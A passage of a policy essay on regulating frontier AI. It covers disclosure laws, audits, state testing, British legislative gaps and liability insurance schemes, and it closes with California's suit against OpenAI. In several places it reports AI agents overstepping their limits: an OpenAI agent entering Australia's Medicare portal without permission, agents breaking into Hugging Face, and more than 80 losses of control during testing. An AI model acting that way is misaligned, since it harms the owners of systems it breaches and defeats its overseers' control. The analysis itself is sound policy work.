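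A president can obtain a pledge in weeks, but it leaves out every company that does not sign, including the Chinese developers of many open-weight models. It also lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what precautions they take and how they protect their model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion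 in damage, in a single incident.

The state's attorney general can sue a company that publishes no framework, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but the state does not judge whether the precautions are good enough. A company can therefore make compliance easier and reduce its legal risk by promising less. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this incentive, because customers and journalists can compare them.

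The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 million by skipping a promised test and releasing its model early, and the state has an even chance of finding out. The expected fine is at most $500,000, so the company would still profit from skipping the test. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so at the same odds the expected fine could be as high as $300 million, far more than the $10 million gain.

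New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, where California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and repeat offenders can be fined up to $3 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

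Disclosure laws do not cover developers below their thresholds, probably including DeepSeek, the maker of R1. They also give the state no way to stop a company that discloses a bad precaution and then follows it.

### Compulsory audits by private bodies

An audit law makes a company pay an outside auditor to check its claims. The state requires the audit and may license the auditors. The California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required a yearly audit. In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice have agreed to let qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find an evaluator.

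A joint committee of the Australian parliament has recommended closer scrutiny of AI companies. Its final report envisages evaluators working inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. An embedded evaluator might see an agent misbehave in an internal test, which a visitor with access only to the finished model could not.

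The usual weakness of outside audits is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress then set up a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

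A field experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues picked auditors at random for some of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

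A government could copy this by charging developers a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and having its testing institute repeat a sample of their tests. The method would work less well for AI because few evaluators are qualified, so each will probably assess the same few developers repeatedly. Tests of a model's behaviour are also harder to repeat reliably than smoke readings.

Auditors also need a standard. In *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreements about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Until there is a standard, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures but not that the procedures are adequate.

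### A legal duty to prevent harm

Parliament can also hold a company responsible for the outcome of its precautions without specifying what they must be. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". If the state prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Like the general duty on American chemical plants, the law does not depend on a list of known dangers, so it covers machines invented after 1974. A duty on AI developers could work the same way.

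The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in September that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. For most of a model's dangerous abilities, that is the developer. The developer chooses the training data, runs the tests and holds the logs, while a hospital that buys the model can do none of this.

A duty of this kind depends on someone deciding what is reasonable. In a factory, inspectors and courts can draw on decades of accepted practice. Courts judging AI developers would have mostly the developers' own practices to go on, so a careless industry could set its own low standard unless a regulator published guidance.

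#### Australia's failure-to-prevent offence

The Australian review that followed the Medicare breach suggested criminal liability for AI developers. Information Age quotes the review as saying this would apply where a company "is responsible for developing an AI model that engages in ..." and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Home affairs minister Tony Burke compared the problem to someone claiming not to know a gun was loaded.

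The offence resembles one in Britain's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australia adopted a similar law on foreign bribery in 2024. Such laws make companies easier to convict because prosecutors need not prove that the directors knew of the bribe.

In a bribery case, however, a person has committed a crime. An AI model cannot commit one, so the Australian proposal refers to "harmful conduct", and the scope of the offence depends on how that term is defined. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without permission, but Prime Minister Albanese called the direct implications minor. If the harm must be serious, the offence would not cover the incident that prompted it. If any unauthorised access counts, OpenAI would have to defend its decision to run a model without the usual safeguards.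 Even then, Australian prosecutors would need evidence stored in the United States.

The offence also has gaps. It applies only after harm has occurred, and it is unclear whether a user who retrains an open-weight model counts as its developer. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, but the recommendation on this point is only to consider options.

### Testing by the state

State testing replaces the company's judgement of its model with an official one. Britain and the United States test models by agreement with developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to do so. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. A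 developer that refuses access risks the same fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover.

The duties on developers began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, which gave it a year to prepare. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

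Australia would divide the work between the AI Safety Institute, which would test models, and a new regulator, which would impose "significant penalties" on companies that break their security obligations, refuse independent checks or are slow to report incidents. According to Piper Alderman, other proposed duties would require companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development, publish their safety frameworks and respond when the government updates its standards.

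Separating testers from enforcers has some of the advantage of letting NASA collect pilots' reports, since companies may be franker with people who cannot fine them. The Australian parliamentary committee went further and recommended that regulators be unable to penalise a company on the basis of information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. But a regulator that depends on another body's tests needs a right to see the results and order more tests, because otherwise an alarming result could stay with people who have no power to act on it.

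Government testing can cover only some risks, but a company may treat a clean result as official approval.

### The power to stop a model

The strongest power is to forbid a model's training, release or continued use. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The EU courts can review its decisions. The frontier laws of California and New York give those states no such power. The measures Australia announced in November mention penalties but no power to halt a model.

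A regulator will probably also need measures between a warning and a shutdown. Without them, it will hesitate to act against a model that thousands of hospitals and banks use, because shutting it down would itself harm people. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) recommends that officials begin with persuasion and move step by step to harsher sanctions if it fails. For a closed model, the steps could include switching off the model's internet access, limiting it to vetted customers and pausing new sign-ups.

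Regulators will often have to act on uncertain evidence. An order with a fixed expiry date and a quick appeal process would reduce the damage from stopping a harmless model by mistake.

The Australian parliamentary committee also proposes a licence for large data centres, covering electricity, water and location. The licence could eventually give officials leverage over the companies that train models there, but it would not provide information about what a model can do.

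### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has an expert testing institute but almost none of these powers. On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded at the same session, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*.

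Developers assured a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. However, Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports evidence that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. MPs could not tell whether a model that one company considered safe would have failed another's test.

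The committee identified ten gaps. California and the EU have filled some of them, and Australia proposes to.

| Gap in British law | California, in force | EU, in force | Australia, proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Defines catastrophic risk, companies set their own thresholds | Defines systemic risk, companies largely set the acceptable level | Not yet decided |
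| Power to examine models | None | Yes | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies disclose whether they used outsiders | Mostly through the voluntary code | Yes |
| Controls on training, testing and internal use | Companies report risks from internal use | Partly, for models that reach the market | Security controls at every stage |
| Safety evidence before release | Published report at release | Report to the Commission under the code | Details undecided |
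| Incident reporting | Yes, for a narrow class of incidents | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes, "rapidly" |
| Power to stop a model | None | Yes | Not announced |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No special rule | Same duties as closed models if they pose systemic risk | Not announced |
| Liability and redress | No right to sue under the act, except for whistleblowers | Mostly left to other laws | Criminal offence under consideration |
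| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for reports of breaches | Under consideration |

The gap on internal use is becoming more urgent. The AI Security Institute said in a letter to Prime Minister Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is accelerating, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The committee wants safeguards to apply while companies are still developing a model.

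The gap on definitions is probably the hardest to fill, and most of the others depend on it, since a regulator can't verify that a risk is acceptable until somebody has decided what is acceptable. The committee gives this decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. This keeps the institute out of political decisions and helps preserve its working relationship with developers. Ministers may not want the job, because publishing a limit would show how much risk they are prepared to accept.

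The proposed regulator could require independent verification, pause dangerous training or tests, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Developers of designated high-risk systems would need to support their safety claims with evidence. A material change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, a rule that would have helped with the 737 MAX.

#### Five approaches

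The committee doubts that any single law would be enough and names five approaches that may be needed together. Targeted legislation deals with known risks, such as a model that testing has shown can attack hospital networks. A statutory duty to prevent harm covers risks that nobody has listed. A digital rights framework gives people a remedy when, for instance, an AI system wrongly refuses them a benefit. Criminal law deals with people who misuse models, and an international convention would cover developers abroad.

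Each approach covers a weakness of another. Criminal law does not address an agent that escapes by accident, but the duty to prevent harm would. That duty would have little practical force against a Chinese company with no British office, so the committee wants an international convention. It notes that most of the best models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach, but says that negotiations must not delay protection at home.

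The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says the law on AI is already fragmented and hard to navigate, and calls for one regulator to set policy and enforce it. Adding five new approaches without such a regulator could make the law harder still to navigate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee partly accepts this concern, since it asks ministers for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

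The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The government normally replies to committee reports within two months and can reject their recommendations. Burnham has offered a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and guardrails that he wants other countries to agree to.

### Ball's licensed private regulators

Some people want governments to delegate most AI regulation to private bodies. Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed such a scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A public authority would license private bodies, which would write safety standards for developers and certify those that met them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.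 The authority would supervise the private bodies and could revoke their licences.

Ball argues that government agencies are slow, short of technical staff and prone to expand their powers. Private bodies could pay competitive salaries to experts and revise their standards every few months. Several could try different methods, and the authority could compare the results. The scheme also addresses the fear that a single regulator would control everything people may do with AI.

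Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their version, the government decides how much risk is acceptable by setting required outcomes, and developers must buy regulatory services from a licensed private body.

Competition between the private bodies could also reduce safety. A developer will prefer the body that certifies it quickly and asks for the fewest changes, so a strict body may lose its clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage investments paid agencies to rate those investments and could switch agencies. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed.

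The threat of losing a licence is meant to address this. But if one body certified three of the six largest developers, revoking its licence could expose all three to lawsuits, and officials might hesitate. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Arthur Andersen's collapse had already left only four large accounting firms, and the prosecutors settled for $456 million and a promise to reform. Ball's scheme would need enough private bodies that the government could close one without exposing several large developers to lawsuits.

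### Companies that ask for regulation

Frontier developers have become some of the most prominent supporters of AI laws. OpenAI has called for national rules for the largest companies, with independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*. IBTimes UK reports that the principles Dario Amodei proposed in November include measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

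Companies may make such requests because they fear less careful rivals or because large companies can pay for compliance more easily than small ones. A $5 million audit would take 0.025 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one with sales of $20 million. California's $500 million threshold removes most of this problem, because the same audit would cost the smallest company in the top tier 1 per cent of its revenue.

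The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. His examples included licences that kept new competitors out. Economists now call this regulatory capture, and it can happen without corruption. Officials can come to share the industry's view of a problem because nearly everyone who understands the problem works in that industry.

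Governments already depend on the developers for knowledge. Two days before he warned MPs about AI, Burnham pressed Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the pace of progress. It would have been odd not to consult them. The British institute also competes with the developers for staff. Barring anyone with industry ties would be a poor remedy, as Collin Burns's brief tenure at the American testing centre showed.

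A company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law is good, so it helps to look at which clauses the company opposes. A developer that welcomes audits but wants to choose the auditor, or welcomes reporting but wants immunity for everything it reports, is asking the public to trust it where their interests differ most. Governments can also reduce companies' control over expertise by paying university researchers to test models and by publishing the advice that companies give.

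### Whether a government can delegate its duty

Legal systems generally let the state use private companies to do its work, but they may still hold it responsible when the work goes wrong. The European Court of Human Rights considered this in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014). In 1973, Louise O'Keeffe was sexually abused by the principal of her school in County Cork, which the state funded and the Catholic Church managed. A parent had complained about the principal in 1971, but the church manager did not pass the complaint on. School inspectors visited mainly to judge the teaching.

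The court held that Ireland had violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment. It did not object to the church running the school, but it held that a state could not avoid its duty to protect children by leaving their schools to private bodies. Ireland knew from past prosecutions that adults sexually abused children, yet it had no effective system for detecting abuse in schools and no channel for complaints to reach the state.

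No court has applied *O'Keeffe* to AI, and the case concerned children in compulsory education, who have an unusually strong claim to protection. Its reasoning still gives a sensible test. A government can leave making a model safe to its developer and much of the checking to auditors, but it has to decide how much risk is acceptable, have its own way of learning that a company has failed, and be able to step in.

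The White House accord fails this test because the government has no legal right to information and no power to intervene. California and New York learn about some failures but let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU comes closest to meeting the test, but it also leaves much of that decision to companies, and its powers will be of little use if the Commission cannot judge a developer's evidence. Britain can judge the evidence better than most governments but has no power to demand it. Australia's proposals could meet the test if the bill due in 2027 lets the regulator stop a model as well as fine its developer.

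Delegation can also fail because the regulator lacks expertise. A regulator with all the necessary legal powers may still accept whatever the company tells it, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident. Governments' duty therefore includes paying for independent experts.

### The American dispute over state laws

In the United States, the division of responsibility between the federal government and the states is also unsettled. Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. It can set a minimum standard and let states require more, as it does with the minimum wage, or it can bar states from adding any requirements of their own.

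Supporters of a federal ceiling on state rules say that a model trained once and sold everywhere should not face fifty sets of rules, that weapons and cyberattacks are national concerns, and that few states can afford expert testers. Supporters of state laws reply that California acted while Congress did not. So far the California and New York laws closely resemble each other, so complying with both adds only a modest burden, although it could grow.

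President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

State laws are now harder to challenge for burdening trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on how farmers keep pigs, although most of the affected farmers were outside California. A challenge based on free speech may be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. A developer could argue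 that SB 53 similarly forces it to speak. California could answer that SB 53 concerns product safety, on which governments have long required disclosure.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January after the November 2026 midterm elections. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, plans to rewrite the FRONTIER Act to set minimum federal standards that states could exceed. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes. He posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. Democrats can also block a federal law that would override stricter state rules, so state laws will probably remain the main binding rules for American developers unless judges strike them down.

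Nuclear power offers a precedent for a federal ceiling on state regulation. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress had reserved the regulation of radiation safety for the federal government, though states could still refuse new plants on economic grounds. A federal regulator with inspectors and licences did the work that Congress took from the states. New York's AI law takes effect days before the new Congress meets. If Congress removed state AI laws while federal oversight remained voluntary, it would take away protection that people already have, which is harder to defend than failing to provide it.

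## Who pays when prevention fails

A well-regulated model could still cause a disaster. The developer is the obvious party to compensate the victims, but it can pay only what it owns and what its insurers owe it. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money. A year later, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

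Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk, but insurers are also wary of covering AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 American states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. One reason, EconoFact explains, is that they lack reliable data on past incidents to predict losses.

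Victims and taxpayers bear the losses that the company and its insurers cannot pay. In September 2025, after a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the company and its suppliers, although no law required it to. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that no government can credibly promise to refuse help to a vital industry or to the victims of a disaster. Governments are therefore already insurers of last resort, though they collect no premiums.

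### Regulation, compensation or both

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, so the public would want the company to buy it. But the company can lose no more than $20 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of only $10 million a year. If it thinks only of money, it will refuse. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay money it does not have.

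A government that expects to pay the other $80 billion owes it to taxpayers to require the precaution or charge for the risk. The government also helped create the shortfall, because company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. Limited liability has great benefits, but a state that grants it can fairly ask for proof of insurance in return.

A duty to compensate is harder to establish, since governments do not normally repay everyone who loses money to a criminal. The claim is strong if the state has taken away part of the victims' right to sue or exposed a few people to a loss for everyone else's benefit. In *Couitéas* (1923), a court had awarded the claimant land in Tunisia, but the French authorities refused to send troops to clear its occupants because they feared bloodshed. France's highest administrative court held that the refusal was lawful but that the state had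 to compensate him, since he alone bore a loss imposed to keep the peace.

A government that allows the release of powerful models because most people will gain makes a somewhat similar choice. The French rule covers only unusual losses that fall on particular people, so it would help the patients of one hospital more than millions of fraud victims.

The duties to prevent harm and to compensate for it complement each other, because compensation cannot bring back the dead and even good rules leave some risk. Nuclear law combines them by licensing reactors and arranging in advance who will pay if one fails.

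### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability. It has renewed the act several times, most recently through 2065. The July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives the current figures.

The owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, which costs about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. If a court finds that this may be too little, it can add up to 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides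 whether to provide more.

A single-reactor accident that caused $25 billion of damage to the public would work out as follows.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | Share of a $25 billion loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million | $0.50 billion |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
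| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount | $8.74 billion |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the act does not name a source for the money in the last row. The reactor owners' money would also arrive slowly. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full charge of $165.9 million per reactor would take almost seven years to collect. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same charge for it, which is less than 1 per cent of the damage, although it would also lose the reactor.

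In return for the cap, the public gets an assured source of compensation and an easier way to claim it. Owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

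No American accident has exceeded the first layer, so nobody knows how well the other layers would work. The Fukushima disaster has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents.

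### Five developers in place of 95 reactors

Suppose that an AI model causes $25 billion of damage and that its developer has $500 million of insurance, which is more than OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. Suppose also that the scheme covers the five American frontier developers that Tom's Hardware counted. If each paid the maximum owed for a reactor, $165.9 million, the five would contribute about $830 million. With the insurance, that would cover about 5 per cent of the loss.

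An equal split of the $15.76 billion that the reactor owners would pay comes to about $3.15 billion for each developer. Covering the whole loss left after insurance would cost each $4.9 billion. Google could pay $3.15 billion from less than two weeks' profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors' money and would find that much harder. Congress could instead divide the bill by revenue or by the computing power each company uses.

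A pool of five is also fragile. The nuclear pool loses about 1 per cent of its money if the owner of one reactor defaults on its payment, but a pool of five developers loses a fifth if one goes bankrupt. The other four would then owe $3.94 billion each. The developer that caused the disaster is also the most likely to go bankrupt. Because developers use similar safety techniques, one failure might also lead to several claims in the same year.

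One advantage of a small pool is that each developer would have a strong reason to check its rivals' precautions, because it would pay a fifth of the bill for any rival's disaster. Reactor owners already check each other's precautions, though competition would make this harder for AI developers.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI, in which private companies pay for the first layers of loss and the government pays for the excess. In exchange for committing in advance, the government could demand security measures, transparency and premiums. According to the paper, Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue, but that is partly because no accident has yet reached the top layer.

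### Vaccines and terrorism

American vaccine makers faced a wave of lawsuits in the early 1980s, and several stopped production. In 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has since paid out more than $5 billion. A tax on each dose funds the program, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a measles, mumps and rubella shot. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If a listed injury occurred within a listed time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000.

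The moral case for this vaccine compensation scheme is unusually strong, because the government recommends vaccines, many schools require them, and each vaccination also protects other people. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) doubts that the same reasoning justifies using public money to underwrite private AI, which less clearly produces a public good. Funding the scheme through a tax on developers would answer part of that objection. The objection is also weaker when AI harms third parties than when it harms its users.

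After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses this cover and commits the government to sharing the largest losses. Once the industry's insured losses pass $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $700 million loss would pay $300 million, and the Treasury would pay $400 million. The scheme covers up to $100 billion of losses a year, and the Treasury can recover some of its costs through a surcharge on policyholders.

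Insurers therefore keep enough of the risk to have a reason to be careful about what they insure. A similar law for AI could stop insurers from excluding AI risks altogether. The existing law would rarely help, because it applies only to attacks meant to coerce the public or influence the government, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to do either.

### Trout's proposal

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, wants to charge developers for the insurance that governments already provide. He would make developers alone strictly liable for catastrophic harm, because they can prevent it at the lowest cost. Any company training a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk.

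In the earlier example, a fee equal to the average loss that the company could not cover would be 1/1,000 × $80 billion, or $80 million a year. The $30 million precaution would halve both the fee and the company's own expected loss, saving the company $50 million in total, which is more than the precaution costs. Trout notes that the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants did not reward precautions in this way. The NRC calculated them from a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

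The risk is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. Each answer's score is ln(actual share ÷ predicted share). If 30 per cent of experts choose an answer that respondents expected 15 per cent to choose, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer that 40 per cent choose when respondents expected 60 per cent scores about −0.41. The idea is that people tend to overestimate how many others share their view, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

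Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests fining collusion, making sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that rewards projects with many backers. A project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $25 million, of which the government would add $20 million. If one developer gave the whole $5 million, the government would add nothing.

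Trout admits both methods need more testing. The survey also rewards experts for honest answers, but if none of them knows the chance of a disaster, the fee could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even so, the current implicit fee of zero is almost certainly too low. Trout does not propose replacing regulation with insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argues that insurers can help find out which precautions work, which would make good rules easier to write.

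Alternatively, courts could award punitive damages for small harms that indicate a risk of much larger, uninsurable ones, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good candidate for such damages. Trout objects that American constitutional law may not allow them and that juries would have to guess the size of the larger risk. But they would not require a new agency, and they would respond to events that actually happened.

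### Where the nuclear model fits AI badly

#### Untraceable causes

Tracing an AI-assisted attack to a model is much harder than tracing a radioactive leak to a reactor, as the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions showed. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug, DES, decades earlier could no longer identify the manufacturer. The court let the women sue several makers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market.

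A similar rule could divide the cost of an AI attack among developers. But the DES makers all sold essentially the same drug, while AI models differ in how well they can attack a network and how readily they refuse, so a careful developer with many customers could pay for harm caused by a careless one with few. A collective fund avoids the need to identify one developer, though someone still has to decide whether AI was involved. The vaccine scheme's presumption works because doctors record each dose, but attackers leave no such record of using AI.

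#### Open-weight models

Nuclear law makes the company that runs the reactor pay for an accident. But anyone can run an open-weight model, and most people who do could not pay for a disaster. Trout's fee avoids part of this problem because the developer pays when it trains the model, before it can release the weights. The fee could also be higher if the developer plans to do so.

That would not cover foreign developers or models trained with less computation than the threshold. A large fee could also stop universities and small companies from publishing useful models.

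#### Losses across borders

Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local company, but nobody has settled whether the American developer is responsible too, or which country's law would apply. A purely American fund might pay nothing to foreigners harmed by an American model.

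Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, countries contribute to a shared fund to compensate for nuclear accidents. For an accident in the United States, the fund would currently provide about $57 million, according to the NRC, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the $25 billion loss in the example. Agreeing on a larger fund for AI would be difficult while the leading countries treat its development as a race.

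#### Weaker incentives for care

If developers expect the government to pay for a disaster, they have less reason to be careful. Economists call this charity hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies two conditions for it in frontier AI: a disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the industry must seem too important to let fail. The second condition is becoming more plausible as governments come to depend on the models.

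After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP relied on the government's emergency services and funds. The government largely recovered its costs because BP was rich enough to pay tens of billions of dollars, which a smaller company could not have done.

An insurance scheme could make this worse or better, depending on its price. In the earlier example, capping the company's liability at $3 billion without charging a fee would cut its average saving from the precaution from $10 million a year to $1.5 million. Charging Trout's fee would raise the saving to $50 million. The objection therefore holds against free or badly priced insurance, including the free insurance that governments provide now.

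### Suing developers after the incidents of 2026

No country has a scheme of this kind for AI, so victims depend on ordinary lawsuits. The break-ins by developers' own agents are among the easier cases. A company whose model helps a criminal can blame the criminal, but OpenAI built, ran and supervised the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair business practices law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or many people at once.

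Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and most may have been much less serious than the one at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That reply could hurt the company, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to call foreseeable.

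California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a separate violation. A trial judge counted violations that way in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, and a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022.

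The nuisance claim is promising in California. In 2017 another appeals court there held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier, and the companies later paid $305 million, mainly for cleanup. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids.

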